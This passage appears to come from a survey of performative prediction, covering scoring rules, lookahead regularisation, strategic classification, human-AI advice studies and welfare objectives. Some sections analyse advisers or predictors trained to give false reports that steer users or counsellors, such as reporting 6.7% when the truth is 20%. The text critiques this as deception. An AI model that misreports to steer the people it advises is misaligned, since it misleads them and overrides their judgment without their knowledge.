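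The joint rule has more trouble with a forecaster that has a stake in the decision. If the first forecaster's owner sells option B and values a sale at 1, the forecaster can report 61% for B to an optimistic user, lose about 0.52 against an honest rival, and still gain overall. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes scoring rules for such forecasters. As Chen and colleagues describe the method, the user compensates the forecaster for what it loses when she picks an option it likes less, which makes it indifferent to her choice. To do this, she has to know how much the forecaster has at stake, and the underlying model assumes that the decision doesn't affect the event being forecast.

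## Building the user's reaction into training

Scoring rules reward a predictor for some reports over others and leave it to learn how people will respond, but a designer who already has a model of the response can build it into training. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Rosenfeld, Ravindranath and colleagues, 2020) does this for models whose users look for ways to improve their own results. For instance, a wine producer might use a model of wine quality both to forecast demand for this year's vintage and to decide what to change next year.

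The method is called *lookahead regularisation*. Regularisation adds a penalty to the loss so that training favours some models over others that fit the data about as well. Suppose two measurements of a wine nearly always rise together, but only the first affects quality. A model that relies on the second will forecast almost as well as one that relies on the first, but a producer who uses its coefficients to decide what to change will alter the second measurement, which has no effect on quality.

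### A step along the gradient

Let $x$ be a list of features, $y$ the outcome (higher is better) and $f$ the predictor. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume that each user changes her features to

$$x' = x + \eta\,\Gamma(\nabla f(x)).$$

The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ lists how fast the prediction rises with each feature. The mask $\Gamma$ sets the entries to zero for features the user can't change, such as age, and $\eta$ is the size of her step.

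Rewarding $f$ whenever its own prediction for $x'$ is higher than $y$ would fail even for a linear model. If the model's coefficients are $\theta_j$, the step raises the prediction by $\eta\sum_j\theta_j^2$, summed over the features that users can change, which is never negative. Every linear model therefore predicts that its own advice will work, and training could increase the predicted gain just by enlarging the coefficients. With a flexible model, $x'$ may also land where there are few data, and $f$ can predict very good outcomes there without losing any accuracy on the records.

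A separate uncertainty model $g$ therefore judges the advice. For each $x'$ it gives an interval $[\ell', u']$ that should contain the new outcome with a chosen probability. The predictor then minimises

$$\sum_i (f(x_i)-y_i)^2 + \lambda\sum_i \max\{0,\; y_i-\ell'_i\}.$$

The first sum is ordinary squared loss on people as they are before they act. The second penalises $f$ whenever the lower bound on someone's new outcome is below their present one, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. For example, if a wine has quality 2 and one candidate for $f$ leads the producer to a change with an interval from 1.7 to 3.1, the penalty is 0.3. Another candidate that leads to an interval from 2.1 to 2.5 has no penalty, so training favours it even though the middle of its interval is slightly lower.

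The uncertainty model $g$ must be accurate at the moved points $x'$, but the recorded outcomes are all for the original points $x$. A third model, $h$, learns to distinguish moved points from original ones so that the original records can be reweighted to match the moved points. If a region contains three moved points for every original, each original record there should count three times when $g$ is trained.

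Since each of the three models depends on another, the algorithm alternates between them:

1. Train $f$ on squared loss alone.
2. Move every record one step along the gradient of $f$, and train $h$ to distinguish the moved records from the originals.
3. Convert the output of $h$ into weights, and train $g$ on the weighted original records.
4. Hold $g$ fixed, retrain $f$ on the full objective, and return to step 2.

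The result doesn't exactly match any one of the three answers for a designer, because its accuracy term measures accuracy on people who have not yet reacted, while its penalty depends on the model's effects. It also relies on the assumption that everyone wants a higher $y$, and choosing that goal is a separate problem.

### Curves, wine and diabetes

The synthetic experiment uses outcomes that follow the curve $-x^2$ plus noise, with most of the data to the left of the peak. Even a perfect model of this curve can give bad advice. A user at $x=-1$ sees a gradient of 2, so she moves to $-1+2\eta$. If $\eta = 0.25$, her outcome improves from $-1$ to $-0.25$, but if $\eta = 1.5$, she overshoots the peak and her outcome falls to $-4$. Rosenfeld and colleagues tried three step sizes. With small steps, the ordinary model gave good advice and the penalty stayed inactive. With larger steps, the ordinary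 model sent users past the peak, while the lookahead model was somewhat less accurate but kept users where outcomes were good. With very large steps, the lookahead model failed too, because users landed so far from the data that no reweighting could produce reliable intervals.

The wine and diabetes data don't show how outcomes would have changed if the features had been different. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore fitted a more flexible model to each full dataset and treated its predictions as the true outcomes. The wine data have 13 features, and the linear predictors were trained on part of a subsample of about 30% of the records. When producers could change every feature, the ordinary model's advice was already reasonably good, and lookahead improved on it only with a larger prediction error. When they could change only some features, following the most accurate ordinary model's advice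 lowered quality on average and improved only about 40% of the wines. Lookahead raised that share to as much as 100% with little or no loss of accuracy, and moderate values of $\lambda$ also improved accuracy. It did this by changing the coefficients on the changeable features, sometimes reversing their signs, and making small adjustments to the other coefficients to compensate.

In the diabetes data, patients could change two of ten features, body mass index and a noisier blood measurement. The ordinary model put little weight on the blood measurement because it added little to accuracy. Lookahead put more weight on it, which increased the share of patients who improved and the size of their gains while preserving accuracy. A second version with a quadratic predictor gave different patients different advice and moved them towards regions where $g$ was more certain. The ordinary linear model's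 advice was for everyone to lower their body mass index. This would also have worked according to the stand-in for the truth, but no one could have established that from the training sample alone.

### A daily glass of red wine

Rosenfeld and colleagues motivate lookahead regularisation with the example of a doctor who uses a linear model of heart-attack risk. If alcohol has a negative coefficient, the doctor may recommend a daily glass of red wine, which they say doctors have often done on correlational evidence. Lookahead regularisation doesn't necessarily prevent this mistake, because it assumes that the outcome depends only on the recorded features and that this relationship stays the same when a person's features change.

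Suppose wine has no effect on the heart, but people with good medical care drink more of it, and the data don't record who gets good care. The risk is 10% with good care and 20% without. If 80% of drinkers and 20% of non-drinkers have good care, the risk is 12% among drinkers and 18% among non-drinkers. A model fitted to these data will predict that an abstainer who starts drinking lowers her risk from 18% to 12%. Her risk would stay at 18%, or rise if wine were harmful.

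The uncertainty model won't detect this error, because the data include plenty of drinkers and the estimate of their risk is already precise. More records would only make it more precise. Lookahead guards against advice that takes people where data are scarce, but the doctor's error comes from a cause missing from the data. Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption rules out unobserved causes of this kind and that observational data can't test it. The wine and diabetes experiments can't test it either, because their stand-in for the truth was a regression on the same records. A trial that assigned people to drink or abstain could test the assumption.

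### Users who want the label

A user may care about the prediction itself and not about what it predicts. An applicant wants the loan whether or not the bank is right to give it to her. *Strategic classification*, which Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues formalised in 2016, models this as a game in which the institution publishes a classifier and people then change their features to get a better label. If approval is worth $\beta$ and changing from $x$ to $x'$ costs $c(x,x')$, an applicant picks the $x'$ that maximises

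$$\beta\,h(x') - c(x,x'),$$

where $h(x')$ now denotes the classifier's decision, 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. Unlike a lookahead user, who takes a step of fixed size, she moves just far enough to be approved and stays put if that costs more than approval is worth.

Suppose applicants repay if their true score is at least 60 and default otherwise. Approval is worth 10 to them, and raising the score the bank sees costs 1 per point. If the cutoff is 60, applicants with true scores from 50 to 59 will raise their scores to 60, get loans and default. The bank can anticipate this and set the cutoff at 70. Applicants with true scores from 60 to 69 will then raise their scores to 70, but those below 60 won't, because it would cost them more than approval is worth. The bank therefore approves exactly the people who will repay.

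That accuracy burdens good applicants. Someone with a true score of 62 has to spend 8 on looking better than she needs to be, or the bank rejects her. *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) reports this side effect in its own experiments and says that nobody has adequately resolved it.

The example assumes that extra points don't change an applicant's ability to repay. If the points come from paying off debts, an applicant who moves from 52 to 60 becomes able to repay, and a cutoff of 60 is best for everyone. A cutoff of 70 would shut her out and make applicants who score in the sixties buy points that serve no purpose. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) models this by letting the true outcome depend on the changed features. People respond to a given cutoff in the same way in both cases, but the best cutoff differs, so the designer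 must model what the behaviour causes as well as the behaviour itself.

One response is to build a classifier that relies only on features that affect the outcome. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a classifier has the lowest possible error after any sufficiently large adaptation, if the noise is bounded in a certain way. The paper also shows that such a classifier can align the long-term interests of the institution and its users. The experiments use synthetic data, and a real bank would first have to find out which features affect the outcome.

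### Users who learn from the forecast

Doctors respond to a model's forecasts by drawing conclusions from them, not by changing a patient's features to get a better forecast. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) models a user who reasons perfectly. She sees a forecast, updates her beliefs about the patients in the training data and about how well the treatment works, and then chooses a treatment. The forecast doesn't take her choice into account, because the model learned from patients whom other doctors had treated, and the treatment wasn't one of its inputs.

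Their main simulation can be read as a choice of chemotherapy dose. A patient who weighs 80 kilograms survives 4 months plus one month for each unit of the drug. Earlier patients of that weight received 12 units on average, so the model forecasts 16 months. The doctor can give 10 or 20 units, and gives 20 only if she expects the extra 10 to add more than 5 months.

The next figures follow from these equations if we assume, for simplicity, that the doctor is certain what doses earlier patients received. Suppose she starts with the correct belief that each unit adds a month. Without a forecast, she gives 20 units and the patient survives 24 months. With a forecast, she sees a prediction of 16 months but wrongly believes that earlier patients received 30 units. She knows that 4 of the 16 months don't depend on the drug, so she concludes that 30 units added 12 months, or 0.4 months each. Ten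 extra units then seem to add only four months, so she gives 10 units instead of 20. The patient survives 14 months, ten fewer than without the forecast, even though the forecast was accurate and her reasoning was valid.

The same mechanism can also help. Without a forecast, a doctor who knows the earlier doses but believes that each unit adds only 0.3 months would give 10 units. The forecast of 16 months lets her infer the true effect, and she gives 20. Nyberg and colleagues found both harm and benefit in simulations where the doctor was uncertain about the doses as well as the effect. In this example, the forecast leads the doctor to the wrong dose only if she believes the average past dose was above 24 units, which is twice the true figure.

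Better calibrated forecasts would not help. In another example, earlier patients received either one unit more than baseline of a treatment that helps, or one unit less of a treatment that harms. The forecasts are the same for every patient and perfectly calibrated in both cases, but the right treatment decisions are opposite. A user who is mistaken about which history produced the data switches to the worse option, and the expected outcome falls from 2 to 1. Telling her what treatment the earlier patients received prevents this mistake.

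Nyberg and colleagues call these conditions near-ideal because the model has the right form and the user is fully rational and wrong about only one thing. The result shows that a rational user and an accurate forecast aren't enough to prevent harm. It doesn't show how often decision support harms patients, because the simulations cover only a single forecast, linear relationships and synthetic data, and real clinicians don't update like ideal Bayesians. Nyberg and colleagues suggest asking clinicians what they believe about the training data before deployment, simulating their decisions with and without the tool, and correcting whichever belief leads to harm.

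### Accurate models and good advisers

People also make ordinary mistakes about when to listen. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for a person's accuracy after seeing an AI's answer to a question:

$$\pi = p_H p_{AI} + p_H(1-p_{AI})(1-\mathrm{FAR}) + (1-p_H)\,p_{AI}\,\mathrm{HR}.$$

Here $p_H$ and $p_{AI}$ are the accuracies of the person and the AI, each working alone. HR is how often the person accepts the AI's answer when it is right and she is wrong, and FAR is how often she accepts it when it is wrong and she is right. Suppose she is right 70% of the time. With an AI that is 80% accurate, she reaches 76% if she accepts 60% of the answers that contradict hers, right or wrong. With an AI that is only 70% accurate, she reaches about 87% if her HR is 90% and her FAR is 10%.

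An AI can help a user tell good advice from bad by being confident only when it is right. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) tested this with 110 people, who watched a three-second animation of coloured dots and said which colour was most common. They then saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their own answer. In the table, "discrimination" is the probability that a correct answer from the AI carries more confidence than an incorrect one, so at 0.50 the confidence doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones.

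| AI's accuracy | Discrimination | People before advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

The least accurate AI was no better at the task than the people it advised, but it helped them more than three of the four better AIs did, and as much as the fourth. The fourth should have helped more. If people's errors were independent of the AI's and they always chose the right answer when either they or the AI had it, the fourth AI's group would have reached about 84% and the least accurate AI's group about 81%. Each group had only 21 to 23 people. They also saw the correct answer after every trial, so they could learn how reliable the AI's confidence was, which a doctor who waits years for an outcome can't do.

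The best way to advise people changes as they improve. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes raters whose unassisted accuracy rose from 75.1% in one wave of experiments to 82.7% in a later one. By then, showing them the evidence an AI had gathered no longer helped significantly, and a form of assistance that included the AI's judgments and confidence made them less accurate than they were without help. A system that combined human and AI judgments according to confidence reached 90.3% accuracy.

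Making advice more convincing is no substitute for building the user's reaction into training. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only an AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among people given neutral explanations and lower among those given either of the two kinds of explanation that varied in persuasiveness.

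Some users would do better to defer to the AI more, though. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) had 95 people judge tutors' responses with help from GPT-4. Experienced tutors often overrode the AI when it was right, while people with no tutoring experience followed it more consistently and gained more from it. People with AI help did better than people without it, but the AI alone did better than either group.

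### When the model of the user is wrong

These findings suggest training an adviser on how accurate its user is after hearing the advice, but this training can reward misreporting. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on choosing pension portfolios, most people moved in the direction the AI recommended but still gave considerable weight to their first judgment. Suppose a user thinks a risk is 40%, the truth is 20%, and she moves 60% of the way towards any advice. An honest report of 20% leaves her at 28%. A report of 6.7% takes her to 20%, so an adviser trained on the accuracy of her final estimate will report 6.7%.

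That false report helps only the user whom the designer had in mind. Someone who trusts the adviser completely will believe 6.7%, when an honest report would have given her the right answer. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) uses a forecasting game to compare unadjusted advice with advice meant to offset how people combine it with other sources. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) argues for modelling each person's habits of accepting and rejecting advice. Personal models would reduce the mismatch between novices and experts, but a user who learned that her adviser exaggerates would start to discount its advice, making the model of her out of date.

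Small errors can also undo strategic classification. In the bank example, the cutoff of 70 works only if a point costs applicants 1. If it costs 0.5, everyone from 50 upwards can reach 70, and the bank lends to defaulters again. If it costs 2, only those from 65 upwards can, and the bank rejects people in the low sixties who would have repaid. The standard theory also assumes that applicants know the classifier and respond to it optimally, as the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) instead lets users be unsure which of several classifiers they face, and *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) allows for costs that are uncertain and depend on the decision rule.

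Past behaviour may not reveal the error. In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Feder, Horowitz and colleagues (2022) consider a streaming service that labels a film "a 92% match". One user takes the label as a sign that she will like the film, and another suspects that the film's makers paid for the label. Feder and colleagues prove that two users can produce identical data and still need different predictive models once conditions change, because they hold different beliefs about what causes what. In their experiments, even a rough guess at a user's type improved predictions in new conditions, but they conclude that a wrong model of users can make such predictions poor.

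A designer who leaves the user out of training implicitly assumes that she doesn't react. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, argue that designers should state their assumptions as *formal interaction models*. In such a model, the AI system and each user have an internal state, a rule for how inputs change that state, and a rule for how the state produces outputs. The system's outputs are inputs to the user, and vice versa. These models describe what changes inside each person, whereas performative prediction describes how a whole population's data respond.

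Their example is a viewer who gets bored. Her attention halves at each step and then rises by the quality of the video she has just seen, and her watch time is her attention multiplied by the video's quality. If quality stays at $q$, her attention settles at $2q$ and her watch time at $2q^2$. If the platform then raises quality by 10%, a test that covers only the next video would show a 10% rise in watch time, but the rise reaches 21% once her attention has adjusted. A platform that treated her attention as fixed would therefore undervalue good videos.

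Dean and colleagues list four uses for such models: building them into simulators and training, monitoring real interactions, anticipating effects on society, and controlling those effects. Most of the recommender-system papers they survey try to anticipate or control effects, and far fewer deal with monitoring. Monitoring would reveal that a model of the user is wrong, and it requires estimating people's responses from deployment data.

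## Choosing which outcomes a predictor should promote

A designer who knows how people will respond to each report still has to decide which response to aim for. Kim and Perdomo (2023), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, treat this as choosing a loss function. Their main example is the early-warning systems that US school districts use to find students who may not graduate. If a student gets help because of a low score and then graduates, the system has served its purpose even though its forecast looks wrong.

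Suppose a school's predictor can report one of three probabilities that a student will graduate. If it reports 0.3, the school assigns her a tutor and she graduates with probability 0.70. If it reports 0.6, nothing changes and she graduates with probability 0.60. If it reports 0.9, she gets no tutor, but the score encourages her and she graduates with probability 0.65. The table gives the expected loss of each report under three loss functions, the last of which is for a school that considers the cost of a tutor equal to 0.08 of the value of a graduation.

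| Report | Chance of graduating | Squared loss | Non-graduation | Non-graduation plus tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Squared loss is lowest at 0.6, which is also the only correct report of the three. The report with the lowest squared loss isn't always correct, as the biased coin showed. A loss that counts only non-graduation ignores accuracy, so its best report is 0.3, a forecast that is wrong by 40 percentage points. If the loss also includes the cost of tutors, the best report is 0.9, because encouraging the student with an inflated forecast costs less than tutoring her.

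A school that wants both accuracy and graduations could add $\lambda$ times the non-graduation loss to squared loss. The best report is then 0.6 when $\lambda$ is below 1, 0.9 when it is between 1 and 1.6, and 0.3 when it is above 1.6. A small change in the school's priorities can therefore shift the best report from an accurate forecast to one that greatly overstates the student's chance of graduating, and a further change can shift it to one that understates her chance by even more. She is least likely to graduate after the accurate report, so someone who wanted her to fail would also choose it.

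### One model for many losses

Developers usually fix the loss before training, and anyone who later wants a different one has to retrain. For this student, retraining would be wasteful, because her probability of graduating after each report doesn't depend on the loss. Anyone who knows those three probabilities can work out the best report for any loss in the table.

Kim and Perdomo extend this idea to a whole population under a restriction they call *outcome performativity*: a report can affect only the outcome of the person it is about. Each person's features $x$ come from a fixed distribution, the predictor makes a report $\hat y$, and the outcome happens with probability $p^*(x,\hat y)$. Each set of features therefore has its own response map.

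A *performative omnipredictor* is a learned model $\tilde p(x,\hat y)$ of these probabilities that works for many losses at once. For any loss $\ell$, one can read off a rule

$$\tilde f_\ell(x) = \arg\min_{\hat y}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\tilde p(x,\hat y)}\,\ell(x,\hat y,y),$$

which gives each person the report that would be best if the model were right. The model is an omnipredictor if, for every loss in a chosen collection, the true expected loss of this rule is at most a small margin above that of the best rule in a comparison class $\mathcal H$.

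The true probabilities $p^*$ would meet this standard exactly, but they may be too complicated to learn. Kim and Perdomo prove that a simpler model that meets the standard always exists when the losses are bounded and there are finitely many possible reports. Its size depends on the number of reports, the margin, and how hard it is to compute the losses and the rules in $\mathcal H$, but not on how complicated people's responses are. The guarantee only compares the omnipredictor with the rules in $\mathcal H$. If $\mathcal H$ contains only rules that give everyone the same score, the omnipredictor need not do much better than the best of those.

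Fitting a standard model to the probabilities can fail badly. Suppose that a high score raises graduation from 50% to 70% for half the students and lowers it to 30% for the rest, and that a low score has the opposite effects. If the school assigns scores at random, neither a student's type nor her score predicts graduation on its own. A logistic regression on the two therefore outputs 50% for everyone, which is useless for choosing a score under either goal. Adding the product of the two variables would fix this example, but in general a developer won't know which terms are missing. Kim and Perdomo instead correct the model wherever it misjudges a loss:

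1. Start with a probability of one half for every person and report.
2. For each loss and each rule in $\mathcal H$, compare the expected loss that the model predicts for the rule with the loss it would really have. Do the same for the rules read off from the model itself.
3. If some pair differs by $\varepsilon$ or more, adjust the model's probabilities for the reports that this rule would make, in the direction that closes the gap. Then return to step 2.
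4. Stop when no such gap remains.

Each correction brings the model closer to the true probabilities by at least a fixed amount, so the process has to end. With losses between 0 and 1, three possible reports and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, it takes at most 1,200 corrections.

When the procedure stops, the rule chosen for a given loss has the lowest expected loss under the model. The model's estimate of expected loss is off by less than $\varepsilon$ for this rule and for each rule in $\mathcal H$, so no rule in $\mathcal H$ can have a true expected loss that is lower by more than $2\varepsilon$. Checking the rules derived from the model is essential because a rule that picks the most promising report tends to pick reports whose benefits the model overestimates.

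### Why the reports have to be random

The comparison in step 2 requires knowing how each rule would perform if the school used it. Deploying thousands of rules in turn is impractical, but if the school gives each of $k$ possible reports to a random $1/k$ of its students, it can evaluate every rule $h$ on the same records:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss of } h\big] = k\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{random}}\big[\ell(x,\hat y,y)\,\mathbf 1\{h(x)=\hat y\}\big].$$

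The indicator $\mathbf 1\{h(x)=\hat y\}$ keeps only the students who happened to get the report that $h$ would have given them, and the factor $k$ compensates for leaving out the rest. Chen and colleagues used the same kind of weighting to score forecasts of several options. With three possible reports, Kim and Perdomo's bound implies that about 93,000 students are enough to estimate ten losses for each of 1,000 rules to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, and about 143,000 are enough for a million rules.

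Ordinary school records usually can't replace this experiment. Students with low scores were mostly struggling already, so the records mix the effect of the score with the effect of whatever caused the score. They may also contain no struggling students with high scores. Kim and Perdomo leave the problem of learning from such records to future work.

Random reports have a downside, since many of them are false. In the invented case, the student's chance of graduating averages 65% during the experiment, compared with 70% if she had a tutor. The school could make the more harmful reports less often without ruling any out, but it would then learn less about them.

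### Responses that the method leaves out

Outcome performativity treats people's features as fixed, so it rules out strategic classification. It also rules out reports that change who gets scored, for instance by leading families to move to another school. The population may still change for reasons unrelated to the reports, as long as the designer specifies the possible changes before training. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), which uses the same set-up, mentions a narrower version in which only an incorrect classification can affect the outcome.

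Interactions between people are a more serious omission. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a driver's travel time depends on the recommendations other drivers receive, so car navigation doesn't fit the framework in any simple way. The same difficulty would arise if the school had only 20 tutors, because the student's low score might get her a tutor only when few other students scored lower. Her chance of graduating after a report of 0.3 would then depend on everyone else's reports, so no single number could represent it.

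### Making welfare the objective

An omnipredictor can be used with any loss in its collection, including one that rewards dropping out, so somebody still has to choose the goal. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, argue that developers should explicitly aim to improve people's lives when they build models for social settings. They borrow a common formula from welfare economics:

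$$W(\pi;w)=\mathbb{E}\big[w(x)\,u(x,y;\pi)\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy that decides who gets what, $u$ is how much a person benefits, and $w$ is the weight a planner chooses to give that person. Accuracy is a special case in which everybody benefits equally from a correct prediction and has equal weight. A developer who maximises accuracy has therefore chosen whose benefit counts, perhaps without realising it.

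Suppose the school has one tutor, who could raise either the invented student's chance of graduating by ten points or a classmate's by seven, from 30% to 37%. If both students have equal weight and graduating is worth the same to each, the tutor should go to the first student. If the planner doubles the classmate's weight because she has had fewer opportunities, her seven points count as 14 and she should get the tutor. The result is the same if the weights are equal but graduating is worth twice as much to her. People can investigate how much graduating is worth to her, but they can't determine from data what her weight should be.

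Rosenfeld and Xu describe a school that uses past records to predict which students will pass an exam with extra help, and admits them to a support programme. Even if the predictions are excellent, some students may decline and leave places empty, and others may learn how to look suitable. The predictions also don't measure how much passing would benefit each student. Rosenfeld and Xu think research on performative prediction has concentrated too much on accuracy, treating correct predictions as the scarce resource when the scarce resources are usually places or money.

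Under the proposal, designers must choose the goal explicitly, which is better than leaving the choice implicit in squared loss. But people who disagree about the weights will disagree about the resulting policy, and a predictor trained on one set of weights may give them no help in settling the dispute.

### Forecasting each option

*Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) argues for keeping value judgments out of the forecast. When an institution uses predictions to decide who gets a benefit, such as hospital care or job training, the paper argues that the institution should usually predict the *potential outcomes*, meaning what would happen to a person under each available decision.

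One of their examples comes from a study of pneumonia patients in Pittsburgh, where a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. Asthma doesn't protect people from pneumonia. Asthmatics did better because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, and a doctor who took the low score at face value might send them home. If $Y^1$ is the outcome with hospital care, $Y^0$ is the outcome at home, and $D$ is 1 for patients the hospital admits and 0 for the rest, an ordinary forecast estimates

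$$Y = D\,Y^1 + (1-D)\,Y^0.$$

For asthmatics this was nearly $Y^1$, but a doctor deciding whether to send someone home also needs to know $Y^0$. "High risk" is similarly ambiguous. It could mean that the patient will probably die whatever the doctor does, or that she will probably die unless the doctor intervenes.

Making the forecast accurate given its effects doesn't help. Suppose that asthmatics die 5% of the time in hospital and 20% of the time at home. If doctors send home patients with a score of 5% and admit those with a score of 20%, both scores are wrong. A score of 12.5% is correct if it leaves doctors so unsure that they admit half the patients who get it, but the other half then face four times the risk for no good reason. Reporting both the 5% risk in hospital and the 20% risk at home would tell doctors what they need to know. This differs from the counterfactual forecast in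 the loan example, which was a single estimate of what would happen if nobody saw the report.

Zezulka and Genin also reject the idea that modellers should adjust a forecast to avoid the more harmful kind of error. Which error does more harm depends on what readers will do. Overstating a moderate-risk person's risk of long-term unemployment can keep her out of training if the employment office reserves places for people at moderate risk, but can get her a place if the office helps those at highest risk. Even a correct forecast can do harm, as the 12.5% score does. Perdomo notes that tests can also miss a predictor's influence, because outcomes can match its forecasts so well that it seems to have none.

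Another approach is to train a model directly to recommend the decisions that best serve a chosen goal. Zezulka and Genin illustrate its limits with two caseworkers, Harry and Doris, who disagree about whether to send a worker, Wallace, on a training course. Harry wants to give places to the people who would gain most, and Wallace isn't among his model's top hundred. Wallace is on the list from Doris's model because she wants to help the people in greatest need. Neither list shows how much the course would help Wallace. If the caseworkers had estimates of his prospects with and without it, Harry might find that Wallace would benefit almost as much as the people on Harry's list.

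Better information sometimes removes the disagreement. In earlier work with Swiss data, Zezulka and Genin projected that giving training to the workers at highest risk would narrow the gap between men's and women's job prospects without an increase in overall long-term unemployment, because training helped high-risk workers more. People who favoured efficiency and people who favoured the worst-off could have supported the same policy. Zezulka and Genin acknowledge that this won't always happen, since other research suggests that the people at highest risk often don't benefit the most.

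Potential outcomes are harder to estimate than actual ones because nobody sees how the same patient fares both in hospital and at home. If hospitals have always admitted asthmatics, there are no records of how asthmatics fare when treated at home, which is what the doctor most needs to know. Zezulka and Genin point to newer statistical methods that estimate potential outcomes for individuals, but these still depend on assumptions about why past patients got the treatment they did.

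### Misleading the person who reads the report

A counsellor who reads that a student has a 30% chance of graduating will take the figure as information. If the predictor chose it to get the student a tutor, it has misled the counsellor, even if the outcome is good. Zezulka and Genin explain this objection using a distinction from the philosophy of language between what a speaker communicates and the effect on the listener. "You are standing on my foot" communicates a request to move, and any embarrassment it causes is an effect. A steering report looks like an attempt to inform, but its designer chose it for its effect, and it often works only if readers don't know this.

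In one hypothetical case, choosing predictions to promote an outcome stops working. Employment offices in Vienna give training to high-risk workers, while those in Graz prefer workers at moderate risk. Modellers who want to help women find work label more women in Graz as moderate risks. Caseworkers eventually notice that the scores have shifted, suspect that they understate the risks, and start reserving training for people labelled low-risk, who are more often men. The modellers had predicted how caseworkers would respond to scores they trusted, but the caseworkers responded differently once they lost that trust.

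The same could happen at the school. If counsellors learn that students with a score of 0.3 graduate 70% of the time, they may stop assigning them tutors. The probabilities that made 0.3 look like the best report would then be out of date. But no one knows how quickly real readers would notice, and some never would. If the deception lasted, the argument that steering defeats itself would fail, and the objection to steering would have to be that deceiving people is wrong.

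A false forecast also has little advantage over an honest recommendation when someone else makes the decision. The predictor could output "give her a tutor", and if the counsellor agreed, the student would do at least as well. The false forecast achieves more only if the counsellor would have rejected the recommendation, and in that case the designer is overriding the counsellor's judgment without telling her.

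An alternative is to publish an honest forecast for each option and name a person who will choose. The school would report the student's chances with and without a tutor, and the head of counselling would make the decision and be accountable for it. The head might still choose badly, and a forecaster can gain by misstating the forecast for one option, but people could see and challenge the values behind the decision.

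### When the forecast itself changes behaviour

This solution assumes that the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision. Zezulka and Genin recognise two ways this can fail. Doctors might become complacent after reading that a patient will do well in hospital, or a patient might overhear a forecast and become so alarmed that treatment works less well. They think such effects will usually be small if the person who decides on the treatment doesn't also give it, and if the forecasts stay private or are shared with suitable care.

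*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows why this assumption matters. In its Covid example, officials order social distancing if the forecast probability of many cases is above one half, and many cases follow exactly when there is no order. Any forecast that ignores the officials' choice is then wrong. But the pair of forecasts "many cases without an order, few with one" is correct, and it leads officials to give the order. The paper proves that if we know only which variables affect which, correct forecasts for every option are guaranteed only when the forecast has no influence on the outcome once the option is fixed.

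Suppose instead that the public reads the forecast and stays at home without an order. The forecast "many cases without an order" then becomes false. The forecaster could say "many cases if there is no order and people go out as usual", which might well be true. But officials can't choose whether people go out as usual, so they can't learn from this forecast what will happen if they don't give the order.

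The invented student has the same problem, because her chance of graduating without a tutor depends on the report. Reports of 0.6 and 0.9 both leave her without a tutor, but her chance is 60% after the first and 65% after the second. If no tutors are available, the honest report is 0.6, although reporting 0.9 would raise her chance by five points. Among 1,000 students like her, reporting 0.9 would lead to about 50 more graduations than reporting 0.6, at least until the students learned that the school inflates its scores.

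The experiment with random scores is also incomplete, because it shows how the student does with a tutor only when she has received a discouraging score of 0.3. To separate the tutor's effect from the score's, the school would have to assign tutors and scores independently and compare all six combinations. It could avoid the score's direct effect on students by showing scores only to counsellors, but then students couldn't question a number that affects their education.

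Sometimes there is no single decision maker to inform. In the newspaper's bank-run example, forecasts of 10% and 90% were both correct because thousands of depositors reacted to whichever one appeared. If an editor publishes 10% because the bank is then more likely to survive, she is choosing the outcome. She isn't misleading her readers, though, because the forecast is correct once they have acted on it. A designer could adopt the rule that outcomes matter only when choosing among correct reports. In the student example, the only report this rule would allow is 0.6.

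## Measuring how much a predictor changes outcomes

A designer must know the response map to choose reports for their effects, or to find a report that stays correct after people act on it. The invented examples included a formula for the map, but a real bank has only records of each applicant's features, the report she got and whether she repaid. The bank usually can't tell from these records how the reports affected repayment, however many records it has.

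Suppose applicants differ only in their debt $x$, which runs from 0 to 1, and the bank's model always reports a default probability of $p = 0.5x$. The bank finds that applicants default with probability $0.10 + 0.4x$. The reports may have no effect, in which case debt accounts for all of the $0.4x$. Or debt may contribute only $0.2x$, and the interest rate that follows the report may add $0.4p$, which is another $0.2x$. Both explanations fit the records perfectly because everyone with the same debt got the same report, but they imply different default rates if the bank changes its model. If the new model reports 0% for an applicant with a debt of 0.5, she defaults with probability 30% under the first explanation and 20% under the second.

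Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove a general version of this. The quantity they want is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid X=x,\ \mathrm{do}(P=p)\big],$$

the average outcome for people with features $x$ if somebody sets their report to $p$. When the report is a fixed function of the features, the data don't determine this quantity without further assumptions about how features and reports act. What is missing is *overlap*: for each kind of person, the data must contain the different reports whose effects we want to compare.

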